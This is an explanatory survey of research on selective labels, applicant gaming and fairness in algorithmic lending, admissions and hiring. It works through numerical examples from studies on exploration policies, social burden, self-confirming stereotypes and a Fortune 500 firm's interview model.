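Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender that retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants per round. They took the starting credit scores and repayment rates of Black and white applicants from US data on FICO scores, the country's most widely used credit scores. After each round, scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. This adapts an earlier model by Liu and co-authors. The lender accepted anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%, and a penalty discouraged differences in average score between the two groups.

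The benchmark was an "oracle" lender that saw every outcome, including those of the people it rejected. Robust retraining ended closer to the oracle's stable model than any other method tested, with a distance of 0.212 between their parameters. Its loss was about the same as the oracle's. By the end, it had narrowed the average bounds for rejected applicants to between 16% and 24%.

Accept-only training ended further from the stable model, and adding records from earlier rounds barely helped, because those records also left out the people below the cutoff. A "doubly robust" estimator, a standard correction for missing data, diverged because it requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, and a strict cutoff gives many applicants no chance. Another method fills in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions and repeats until they stabilise. In runs with stronger feedback,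 it matched the oracle's loss despite ending further from the oracle's parameters. Distance to the stable model is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a lender would do.

The main runs gave robust retraining the true value of L_x, 0.15. Other runs gave it a wrong one:

| Value of L_x used | How it compares with the true value | Distance from stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 50% too low | 0.159 |
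| 0.1125 | 25% too low | 0.187 |
| 0.15 | Correct | 0.212 |
| 0.1875 | 25% too high | 0.241 |
| 0.225 | 50% too high | 0.282 |
| 0.287 | Estimated from 2,000 random acceptances | 0.363 |

The loss hardly changed in any of these runs. Setting L_x too low narrowed the bounds, which brought the model closer to the stable one but removed the guarantee that the bounds contain the truth. The bounds apparently still contained it for most applicants here. In a population where repayment falls sharply just below the cutoff, setting L_x too low could make a lender confident in applicants who will default.

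### What accepted applicants cannot reveal

A real lender does not know L_x and cannot work it out from its own borrowers, because two populations can have identical repayment rates above the cutoff and very different ones below it. An expert could suggest a cautious upper limit, but this would widen the bounds. Otherwise, the lender has to accept some applicants regardless of score and observe whether they repay. Valdrighi and colleagues' deliberately high estimate of L_x was 0.457 from 200 random acceptances and still 0.207 from 10,000. So a method designed to work without rejected applicants' outcomes needs either some of those outcomes or outside knowledge.

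Ordinary accuracy checks also miss errors about rejected applicants, because their outcomes are unknown. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates a lender whose first dataset contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of the population. Every later model refused the whole group. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. On the data the lender collected, its AUC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a lender that had started with representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.660, while the other lender's was 0.756.

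Chien and colleagues found that even with less lopsided initial data, a one-time tightening of the first model's approval rule could exclude the group from every later round. Recording errors can also exclude a group. In another of their examples, 70% of a group would repay, but the lender's files wrongly record 40% of those repayments as defaults. The group's apparent repayment rate is then 42%, so a lender with a 50% cutoff rejects everyone in the group.

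Fairness checks can miss unfair decisions when a lender learns only whether accepted applicants repay. A common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender accepts 80 of them from one group and 40 from the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But if the lender can count only the good borrowers it accepted, it calculates acceptance rates of 80 out of 80 and 40 out of 40, a gap of zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this gap is always zero when measured on accepted applicants, however unfair the decisions are.

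If the lender fills in the missing outcomes with predictions and then compares the groups' overall repayment rates, each group's rate will be off by its rejection rate times the average prediction error among its rejected members. For example, if the lender rejects 60% of a group and underestimates those people's repayment rate by 20 points, its estimate for the whole group will be 12 points too low. An algorithm that learns to reduce the measured gap between groups may do so by exploiting these errors, leaving the real gap unchanged.

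### The case for random acceptance

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a lender should base its decisions partly on what it will learn from them, not on predictions alone.

In one simulation, a new bank makes money if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank starts with a cautious credit-score cutoff, collects 10,000 applications, fits a model to the borrowers it accepted and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 70%. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were nearly useless, and more data would not have fixed them. Lower starting cutoffs led to decisions close to the best possible.

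Starting with a low cutoff does not guarantee that a lender will reach the best policy. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts with too strict a cutoff will never reach the best policy if its updates never accept a kind of applicant that it previously refused. Some learning methods behave this way once they make no errors on their training data, because they then have no errors to correct. But many lenders may avoid this outcome, because a model that extrapolates from its borrowers to people just below the cutoff may start accepting some of them, and it can then correct itself.

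Their solution is an "exploring" policy, under which every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. The chance can be small, and the selection need not be random. For example, the lender could accept every hundredth applicant below the cutoff. The lender then weights each outcome by one over the applicant's probability of acceptance, so that the few who are accepted represent all similar applicants.

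Suppose that a lender accepts 5% of the 800 applicants below its cutoff, and 30 of the 40 people it accepts repay. Each of the 30 represents 20 applicants, so the lender estimates that 600 of the 800, or 75%, would have repaid. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that with enough such data, a lender can get as close as it likes to the best policy, whatever policy it started with. But with only 40 loans, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the lender can't tell whether the true rate is above 70%. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take 300 loans, which would require 6,000 applicants below the cutoff at a 5% acceptance rate.

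Kilbertus and colleagues also suggest a policy that accepts everyone above the current policy's cutoff and gives the rest a chance of acceptance that shrinks the further below it they fall. In a test on criminal records from Florida, where the decision was whether to release a defendant, strict cutoffs did slightly better at first. The exploring policies soon overtook them and had made up for their early losses by round 100 of 200. The researchers treated the dataset as complete, although it probably lacked outcomes for people the courts had detained.

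*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* applies the same idea to fairness. Its algorithm penalises both the measured gap between groups and any policy that makes accepted and rejected applicants too different, since predictions about rejected people are then unreliable. In simulated lending, it cut the true gap in equality of opportunity to 0.03, compared with 0.38 for a system that only maximised reward. Existing fairness algorithms that measured the gap on accepted applicants did little or no better than that system, with gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. However, the lender gained about 60% less with the new algorithm than with the reward-maximising system, with a reward of 1,246 instead of 1,625 from a starting balance of 1,000.

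The theory behind that algorithm assumes that every type of applicant the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A variant that always refused the weakest applicants violated this assumption but still kept the gap to 0.05. In a simulated admissions programme based on Brazil's national school exam, the gap was the difference in pass rates between groups, and no method met the target of 0.05. The best result was 0.12, partly because admissions decisions had less influence on who passed.

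### Who pays for what the lender learns

In Kilbertus and colleagues' example, a bank earns 0.3 units when a loan is repaid and loses 0.7 when the borrower defaults. If the 300 trial loans go to a group that repays 75% of the time, the bank earns 15 units from them, plus an average of 0.05 from every later loan to the group. If the group's true repayment rate is 50%, the bank loses 60 units on the trial. Recovering that loss would take 1,200 loans to a group with a 75% repayment rate, which a large lender could manage easily but a small one might not.

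At a 50% repayment rate, 150 of the 300 borrowers default and are left with debt and damaged credit records. The bank then uses this information to refuse people like them. At 75%, the loans allow later applicants from the group to borrow, but 75 people still default. Chien and colleagues warn that random approval can cause such harms, and that people hired at random can face job insecurity. They propose sometimes telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. This also produces new outcomes, but it helps the lender learn only if the changes make people better borrowers.

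A lender can limit the risk by exploring less widely. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose a second, lower cutoff below which nobody gets a loan. The lender accepts a share of the applicants between the two cutoffs and reduces that share as its estimates improve. They prove that this still corrects the estimates if scores follow a single-peaked distribution of known shape with one unknown parameter. In their simulations, exploring further down produced fewer wrong decisions overall but more serious ones, because it meant lending to people with very low scores.

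Another option is to offer a smaller commitment, such as a micro-loan or an internship. Yang and colleagues found that this can cost less overall but slows learning, because someone who would default on a large loan may well repay a small one. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies the simplest case, in which the decision-maker cannot tell applicants apart. The best policy in that case is to start leniently and become stricter as outcomes arrive, which concentrates the risk on the earliest applicants.

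Under any of these schemes, estimates improve most slowly for small groups. Yang and colleagues tested their scheme on US census data, with income above $50,000 as the outcome. The non-white group included only 1,080 high earners, and the estimate for them had not reached the true value when the data ran out. Lenders would therefore need trial borrowers for longest from the groups most likely to suffer from an unlucky first sample.

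Dividing that burden is partly a question of fairness between groups. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, treat it as a negotiation and use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains over what each would have without an agreement. The product is small if any group gains almost nothing, so the solution avoids putting the burden on one group. They tested this on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where patients of some races or ages might otherwise receive more of the experimental doses. Even when groups share the burden fairly, some individual borrowers still have defaults they might have avoided.

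A trial loan can help or harm a borrower, depending on her true chance of repaying. Suppose that repayment raises her credit score by 1 point and default lowers it by 2. If her chance of repaying is 60%, as the lender believes, the loan lowers her score by 0.2 points on average. If the true chance is 80%, the loan raises her score by 0.4 points on average. Trial loans therefore help borrowers whose chance of repaying was underestimated and tend to harm those whose chance was estimated correctly, and nobody can tell the two groups apart beforehand.

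The lender will not be able to settle the question from its later results either. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) counts the costs to decision-makers and applicants separately. It shows that a fairer policy can eventually lower the lender's costs too, if disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point end up in a state that costs the lender less when they receive a loan than when they are refused. But if the lender measures its costs by prediction errors, those costs can also fall because applicants have become less creditworthy and are therefore easier to refuse correctly.

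## Theory: how applicants respond to a selection rule

The theory of repeated retraining takes the distribution map as given and doesn't explain why a new rule changes the applicants. One explanation is that people weigh the effort and expense of raising their score against the value of being accepted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modelled this decision as a game, and most later models of applicant behaviour build on it.

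### A game with a pass mark

The institution first publishes its rule. Each applicant then decides whether to change her features. She does so only if the change gets her accepted and acceptance is worth more to her than the money or effort required. The institution wants to accept the people who were qualified before anyone changed anything. Hardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school admitted pupils by this number, parents could buy books to get their children in, even if nobody read them.

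Suppose a college regards applicants as qualified if they would score at least 70 on its entrance test without coaching. Passing is worth 1 to each applicant. Coaching costs 0.1 per point and raises the score without teaching anything useful, so nobody buys more than 10 points. (Assume that applicants who would break even buy the coaching.) With a pass mark of 70, everyone who would score at least 60 without coaching gets in. If the college raises the mark to 80, it accepts exactly the qualified applicants, because anyone who would score below 70 without coaching would need more than 10 extra points.

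This gain in accuracy requires some qualified applicants to spend on coaching, which none of them needed when the mark was 70. At 80, an applicant who would score 75 unaided has to spend 0.5, and one who would score 70 has to spend 1, which is all that passing is worth to her. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost to a qualified person of being accepted. If qualified applicants are spread evenly between 70 and 100, the burden is 0 at a mark of 70, 0.04 at 75 and 0.17 at 80. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one the institution would have chosen without gaming also imposes a higher burden.

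A college could set its mark below 80 to spare its applicants, and retraining might leave the mark there anyway. If unaided scores are evenly spread and wrongly admitting an applicant counts the same as wrongly rejecting one, any mark from 75 to 80 is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would not move it. This is because at least half of the people who end up exactly on the mark are qualified.

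To choose the most accurate mark, the college has to know what coaching costs and what scores would be without it. Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to the best possible rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of changing from one set of features to another is the difference between a number assigned to each. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably does not exist. Their algorithm also learns from examples of people who have not yet responded to any rule, whereas an institution that has been selecting for years mostly has records of people who have.

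### When one group pays more

Coaching may take twice as much effort for some applicants, because they live far from a test centre or have less spare time. If each point takes 0.1 units of effort for group A and 0.2 for group B, members of group B can gain at most 5 points. The college has to use the same mark for everybody.

| Pass mark | Lowest unaided score that passes, group A | Lowest unaided score that passes, group B | Errors |
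|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Accepts unqualified people from both groups |
| 75 | 65 | 70 | Accepts unqualified members of A (65–69) |
| 78 | 68 | 73 | Accepts unqualified members of A (68–69), rejects qualified members of B (70–72) |
| 80 | 70 | 75 | Rejects qualified members of B (70–74) |

No mark is right for both groups. The sensible choices lie between 75 and 80, and within that range every mistake either favours group A or harms group B. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this holds whenever one group's costs are higher, including when applicants can alter several features at once with linear costs.

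If the two groups are the same size and their scores are evenly spread, every mark from 75 to 80 produces the same number of errors. If group B is smaller, a mark of 80 produces the fewest errors, all of them rejections of qualified members of group B. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good borrower would also choose 80, even if the groups were the same size.

The gap in social burden between the groups also grows with the mark, from 0.04 at 75 to 0.17 at 80. Milli and colleagues count what a qualified person would have to spend to reach the mark, whether or not she spends it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only what qualified people do spend. At a mark of 80, qualified members of group A spend 0.17 on average and those of group B only 0.08, because those in group B between 70 and 74 give up and spend nothing. By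 that measure, group B appears to have the lighter burden, even though the college excludes some of its qualified members.

Milli and colleagues applied their measure to 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cut-off left more of them needing to raise their scores. The gap in burden between the two groups grew with the cut-off for every cost of raising a score by one point the researchers tried. The scores were real but the researchers assumed the costs, so the results indicate who would bear the burden but not how large it would be.

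Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing group B's coaching leaves both groups worse off. In one example, only the institution gains. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the institution starts with a cut-off of about 40, which classifies group B perfectly. It then pays 44% of group B's costs, which lets it raise the cut-off to about 55 and stop accepting unqualified members of group A. Some qualified members of group B now fail, and those who still need to raise their scores to pass pay more than before despite the subsidy. Hu and colleagues point out that an institution could avoid this by keeping its old standard when it introduces the subsidy.

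### Gaming and improvement

All of this assumes that coaching teaches nothing. If applicants could gain the same points only by learning the subject, requiring a higher mark would produce better students, and the burden might be worth imposing. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models an applicant who divides her effort among several activities, some of which improve her and some only her features. The institution sees the features and chooses how to weight them.

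For example, an hour of study might add 2 points to an applicant's test score and 2 to her coursework, while an hour of coaching adds 3 to the test and nothing to the coursework. A college that looks only at the test will get coached applicants. If it weights the test and coursework equally, an hour of study is worth 2 points and an hour of coaching 1.5, so applicants study. Study remains the better choice as long as the test counts for less than two thirds of the total. But if coaching added 3 points to both, coaching would be the better choice under any weights.

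To set those weights, the college has to know that study improves later performance and coaching does not, and its past records can't establish this. In the earlier example, children with more books may do better because they read them, or because educated parents buy books and also help with homework. Rewarding books would improve performance in the first case but only lead families to buy more books in the second, and the records from before the rule could be identical in both. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem of this kind.

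Ordinary model fitting doesn't distinguish features that cause success from features that merely accompany it, because both predict success equally well until applicants start to change them. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, gives the example that paying off debt makes a borrower more creditworthy, while opening more credit cards does not. A lender that rewarded both would eventually see the difference in its repayment data, but only among the people it accepted.

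Even a well-informed institution may not be able to make everyone improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models improvement as reliable but demanding, and manipulation as easy but liable to fail. Applicants just below the threshold always manipulate, since they need only a little luck to pass. Those further away improve if the effort required is low enough. When the effort is very high, nobody improves. Moving the threshold changes which applicants improve and which manipulate, but it can't make a population that only manipulates start to improve. That would require making improvement easier or manipulation less effective.

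Repeated applications strengthen the case for improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model so that improvement lasts but gaming has to be repeated each round, which lets the institution encourage a wider range of behaviour. If gaining a point through coaching takes 0.1 units of effort at every application and gaining it through learning takes 0.25 units once, learning takes less effort for anyone who will apply at least three times. The simulations in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) are consistent with this, as never gaming did better in the long run than random mixtures of gaming and improvement. This argument fits borrowers, who return to lenders throughout their lives, better than students who apply to college once.

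### Expectations that confirm themselves

People's decisions to improve also depend on whether they expect anyone to notice. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed how employers' low expectations of a group can discourage its members from training, which makes those expectations correct even if the group was initially identical to others.

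In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training before they meet an employer. The employer cannot see who has trained, only each worker's group and test result. In one version, the result can be pass, fail or unclear. Suppose 40% of trained workers pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 20% of untrained workers get an unclear result and 80% fail. The job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1. A bad hire costs the employer four times what a good one brings in, so it hires someone with an unclear result only if she is at least 80% likely to have trained.

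| | Trusted group | Distrusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Share the employer believes have trained | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 67% |
| Employer's decision on unclear results | Hire | Reject |
| Chance of getting the job, trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of getting the job, untrained | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% |

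The last row matches the first in both columns, so the employer's experience gives it no reason to change its beliefs. The two groups have the same abilities and training costs, and could swap places without anything else changing.

This trap is harder to escape than the one in the ten-loan example, where the bank's estimate was wrong and a few more loans would have corrected it. The employer's estimate is right, because employers have jointly made it true. If the employer experimented by hiring members of the distrusted group with unclear results, it would find that a third of them had not trained, as it expected. One employer also could not change the workers' incentives by lowering its own standard, because workers decide whether to train without knowing which employer they will meet.

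If the law required employers to treat applicants with the same test result the same way, both groups would have the same reason to train and the difference between them would disappear. Coate and Loury set this policy aside because a regulator rarely sees everything that an employer knew about a candidate. Software may weaken that objection, since it can record every score and cut-off.

Coate and Loury studied a requirement to hire from both groups at the same rate. It sometimes removes the stereotype, for instance when the test reveals little about who has trained, but it can also make matters worse. In their example, employers hire 84% of the trusted group. If the distrusted group makes up less than about 13% of workers, the most profitable way to match that rate is to hire many of its members who fail the test. Training then makes less difference to whether they are hired, and the share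 who train falls from 40% to 20%. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested both predictions in a laboratory experiment. They easily reproduced most features of the case in which the stereotype disappears, but their results diverged from the patronising outcome, so the warning about equal hiring rates has less support than the mathematics alone suggests.

### How a loan changes the borrower

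Decisions can also alter a group's prospects without anyone responding to incentives. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose loans raise the credit scores of borrowers who repay and lower the scores of those who default. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = the sum, over all scores x, of π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank accepts someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score that a loan causes. Liu and colleagues speak of improvement when Δμ is above zero, stagnation when it is zero and decline when it is below zero.

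As in the earlier example of trial loans, repayment adds 1 point and default subtracts 2. A loan then helps a borrower on average if her chance of repaying is above two thirds. Suppose a group has four equal bands with repayment rates of 85%, 75%, 40% and 20%. The bank lends to the best band first and works down.

| Lowest band that gets loans | Share of group accepted | Average change in score | Outcome |
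|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25% | +0.14 | Improvement |
| 75% | 50% | +0.20 | Improvement |
| 40% | 75% | 0 | Stagnation |
| 20% | 100% | −0.35 | Decline |

Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for the relation between the acceptance rate and the change in score. The curve rises while the bank is adding people who are likely to repay, then falls. Past some acceptance rate, the group is worse off than if the bank had made no loans.

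A bank that only maximises profit will not lower a group's average score, as long as its break-even point is at least as strict as the borrower's. A bank that breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment meets this condition and stops lending after the second band. A lender whose interest rates are high enough to profit from borrowers who repay only half the time does not meet it, and its riskiest customers would lose half a point each on average.

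Fairness rules can move a group to almost any point on the curve. Suppose the bank must accept both groups at the same rate and would prefer to accept 90% of the other, much larger group. Because the small group hardly affects its profits, the bank accepts close to 90% of that group too, and the group's average score falls by about 0.21. Liu and colleagues proved that equal acceptance rates cause decline when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and its average score would fall at the acceptance rate the bank prefers for the other group. Equality of opportunity can also lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. It may even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already accepts a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

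The same rules look better when the bank underestimates how often the group repays. If it believes the band that repays 75% of the time repays only 65% of the time, it will lend to the top band alone, and the average score will rise by 0.14. A rule that forced it to accept half the group would raise the gain to 0.20. Liu and colleagues show that underestimation widens the range of cases in which fairness rules help. Selective labels are one reason a bank's underestimates can last.

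In the basic model, a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a refused application lowers a score far less than a default does. But a refused applicant also loses the chance to build a record of repayment. If that loss were equivalent to losing 0.3 points, anyone with more than a 57% chance of repaying would be better off with a loan, and lending would have to be more generous before it caused harm. The model also covers only one round of decisions, because over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the bank's choices.

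### What applicants know, can afford and do

The strategic classification game assumes that applicants know the rule, can make any change that is worth the money or effort it takes, and choose the best response available. Workers in Coate and Loury's model also know what standard they will face. Liu and colleagues don't need these assumptions, because borrowers in their model do not respond to the rule, but predicting whether a lending policy will help a group with their model requires knowing how much a loan changes a borrower's score.

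Podimata writes that applicants seldom have full information about the rule and that researchers have not settled on one model of partial knowledge. Applicants' ignorance can increase the institution's errors. If the college sets its mark at 80 but applicants believe it is 70, people who would score between 60 and 69 buy coaching, reach 70 and fail. Those who would score between 70 and 79 are all qualified, but they buy nothing and also fail. If the college published the mark, those of them in group A would all pass. In other settings secrecy reduces errors, and researchers have derived conditions for both cases. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies partial disclosure, in which applicants start with shared beliefs about the rule and the institution releases just enough information for qualified people to pass.

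In Coate and Loury's model, mistaken beliefs can do lasting damage. If employers were ready to hire everyone with an unclear result, but one group expected them to refuse, only 40% of that group would train. Employers would notice and begin to refuse, as the group had expected. Applicants may also misjudge which features affect the outcome, as the model in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows. They may then work hard on the wrong thing. Some applicants also have less information than others. Milli and colleagues cite evidence that many high-achieving students from poor families never apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

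The models account for affordability by adjusting the cost. If a family can't raise the money for coaching, however much it values a place, Hu and colleagues would assign it a higher cost. The institution usually has to know these costs to set its rule. If coaching actually costs 0.125 per point, applicants can gain only 8 points, and a pass mark of 80 shuts out qualified people who would score 70 or 71 without coaching. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network and found that it still beat a standard classifier when their assumed costs were substantially wrong. But Podimata describes a proof by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) that an institution committing to a single assumed cost has no useful general guarantee unless that cost is exactly right. The spam result comes from one dataset, so it does not remove this risk for a lender or employer whose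 applicants' costs nobody has measured.

Optimal response is the least plausible of these assumptions, and Milli and colleagues call it a strong one. It implies that with a mark of 80, everyone in group A who would have scored between 70 and 79 scores exactly 80, which leaves no scores just below the mark. Real applicants would overshoot to be safe, fall short or not bother. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) finds that standard methods are brittle when applicants depart from the optimal response, and proposes a model in which people respond to a slightly distorted version of the rule. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could raise its mark gradually as applicants learn how the rule works, instead of moving at once to the mark that would be right if everyone responded optimally.

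## Reanalysis of past hiring decisions

An employer can test a new selection rule on its old applications before using it on anyone. The employer applies the rule to those applications and looks up how the selected applicants did. Selective labels limit this test. If the rule selects 100 people and the recruiters interviewed only 12 of them, the employer has no results for the other 88.

### Working around the missing outcomes

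The simplest approach is to compare rules only among the people the firm interviewed. If the firm hired 20% of the interviewees a model ranked high and 5% of those it ranked low, the ranking is informative about people like those interviewed. This comparison can be unfair to recruiters, though, because it leaves out the hopeless applicants they correctly rejected before the interview stage.

Reweighting gives each person a weight of one divided by their chance of selection, the same weight a lender uses when it accepts some applicants at random. Suppose a rule would interview 60 physicists and 40 accountants. Recruiters interviewed one in ten of these physicists and half of the accountants, so the records cover 6 physicists and 20 accountants. The firm hired 2 from each group. The simple average is 4 hires from 26 interviews, or 15%. Reweighting counts each interviewed physicist as ten people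 and each accountant as two, which gives 24 hires from 100 interviews, or 24%. This estimate depends heavily on a few people. If one of the two physicists hired had turned down the job, it would have been 14%.

The lender sets those chances itself, but researchers using old hiring records have to estimate them from the recruiters' choices. If recruiters chose the 6 physicists for their impressive cover letters, and the records leave out cover letters, those 6 are a poor guide to the other 54. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail on such data even when the records are complete. For example, they can fail when recruiters always reject a certain kind of applicant, because the data then includes no hires of that kind to reweight.

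Researchers can test a decision rule on incomplete records by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) developed one such method, contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The standard illustration is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, 100 to each. The most lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return. A stricter judge releases 80, and 14 fail to return. To test a model, researchers use it to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, then remove the riskiest 10. If 7 of those 10 failed to return, 11 failures remain among the other 80, three fewer than under the stricter judge.

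Contraction does not require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done, because all 80 remaining defendants have known outcomes. Random assignment makes the two judges' caseloads comparable, even if judges notice things that the records omit. But the method cannot test a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and it cannot credit a model for recommending the release of someone whom that judge jailed.

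Researchers are still refining these techniques. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and co-authors with improving on the rules of thumb that evaluators use and demonstrating their methods in a real criminal justice setting.

### A Fortune 500 firm's applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applied all three approaches to the records of one large American company. The study first circulated in 2020 and appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. Its data and code are public.

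The company, an unnamed Fortune 500 firm, was hiring for professional jobs in financial analysis, business analysis, data analysis and data science. The study covers 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019, and leaves out campus recruitment and temporary jobs. About 58% of the applicants were Asian, 29% white, 9% Black and 4% Hispanic, and a third were women.

Each opening drew about 200 applications. Recruiters chose whom to interview from information submitted online and rejected about 95% of applicants at this stage. The firm then hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed. Li and colleagues call this share the hiring yield and treat it as the measure of a good interview decision, because each interview takes skilled employees away from other work.

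### Two models, one of which explores

Both models started with data on the 2,617 people interviewed from the 48,719 applications made in 2016 and 2017. Each used 106 features, including education, work history, race and gender, to predict whether the firm would hire applicants if it interviewed them. The predictions were moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.64 (random guessing would score 0.5).

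Li and colleagues then ran the models on the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019, in rounds of 100. In each period, the models had to choose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. After every round, the researchers added new outcomes to each model's data and refitted the model.

The supervised model simply picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

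score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are far from the average, especially on features that vary little in the training data. It shrinks as the model collects outcomes for similar people, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. With a multiplier of 1.96, the score is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the rule ranks applicants by how good they might plausibly be.

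Suppose candidate A has a common background and a 20% predicted chance of being hired, while candidate B has a rare background and a 15% chance. The supervised model would interview A. The table shows what the exploring model does at the start and once it has nine times as much data on people like B.

| Candidate | Predicted chance | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
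| B, at the start | 15% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| B, if similar people do well | 25% | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| B, if similar people do badly | 10% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The exploring model selects B for an interview first. If people like B do well, it keeps selecting them, now mostly because it predicts they will do well. If they do badly, it goes back to selecting people like A. The supervised model keeps selecting people like A in either case. Unlike the lenders that accept some applicants at random, the exploring model selects the kinds of applicants it has the least data on.

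Rules of this kind come from research on "multi-armed bandits", problems like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the idea within a single round of selection. Its algorithm assigns further reviews and interviews to the applicants whose uncertain quality most affects the final choice. In simulations with data from a large American doctoral programme in computer science, it chose better students with the same amount of reviewing and interviewing as the existing process, or comparable students with less. That algorithm learns about individual applicants, whereas the exploring model learns about kinds of applicant and uses that knowledge in later rounds.

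### Who would have got an interview

The two models selected very different people. The recruiters' yield in this table comes from actual hires, and the other yields are estimates from reweighting.

| Method | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring model without race or gender data | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
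| Supervised model with a quota | 19% | About 10% |

Both models would also have selected more women for interviews. Women made up 34% of the recruiters' choices, 41% of the supervised model's and 38% of the exploring model's.

The supervised model's low share of Black and Hispanic interviewees is consistent with the firm's hiring record. These applicants submitted 13% of the applications but made up less than 5% of the hires, so a model trained on past hires is likely to rank many of them low. The exploring model started with the same predictions, and diversity was not one of its objectives. It chose more Black and Hispanic applicants partly because they were rare in the data and partly because they more often had other rare features.

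Removing race and gender from the exploring model's inputs raised the Asian share of interviews from 43% to 63% and lowered the white share from 33% to 23%. The model gives a larger bonus to applicants with less common traits. When race was an input, being Asian counted as a common trait and reduced the bonus. Without it, many Asian applicants received larger bonuses because their education and work histories looked unusual.

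The quota was meant to make interviews match the mix of applicants, but it removed the supervised model's whole advantage over the recruiters. Li and colleagues attribute this to timing. Applications arrived continuously, and the quota required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per 100 applications, however strong or weak that round's candidates were. The exploring model could choose several Black or Hispanic applicants in one round and none in the next. A university that considers all its applicants together would not have this problem.

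### How firm the yields are

A tripled yield is a large claim to rest on reweighting, so the other two approaches matter. Li and colleagues trained another model to predict recruiters' choices, then took the top quarter of interviewees according to each model. Where the supervised model and the recruiter model disagreed, the firm had hired 18% of the supervised model's picks and 7% of the recruiter model's. The exploring model did about as well, with 20% against 6%. These figures come from actual hiring outcomes, but they suggest a yield of about 20%, not 30%. The higher estimates are still possible, since the models could choose from a much larger pool when they were not limited to interviewees.

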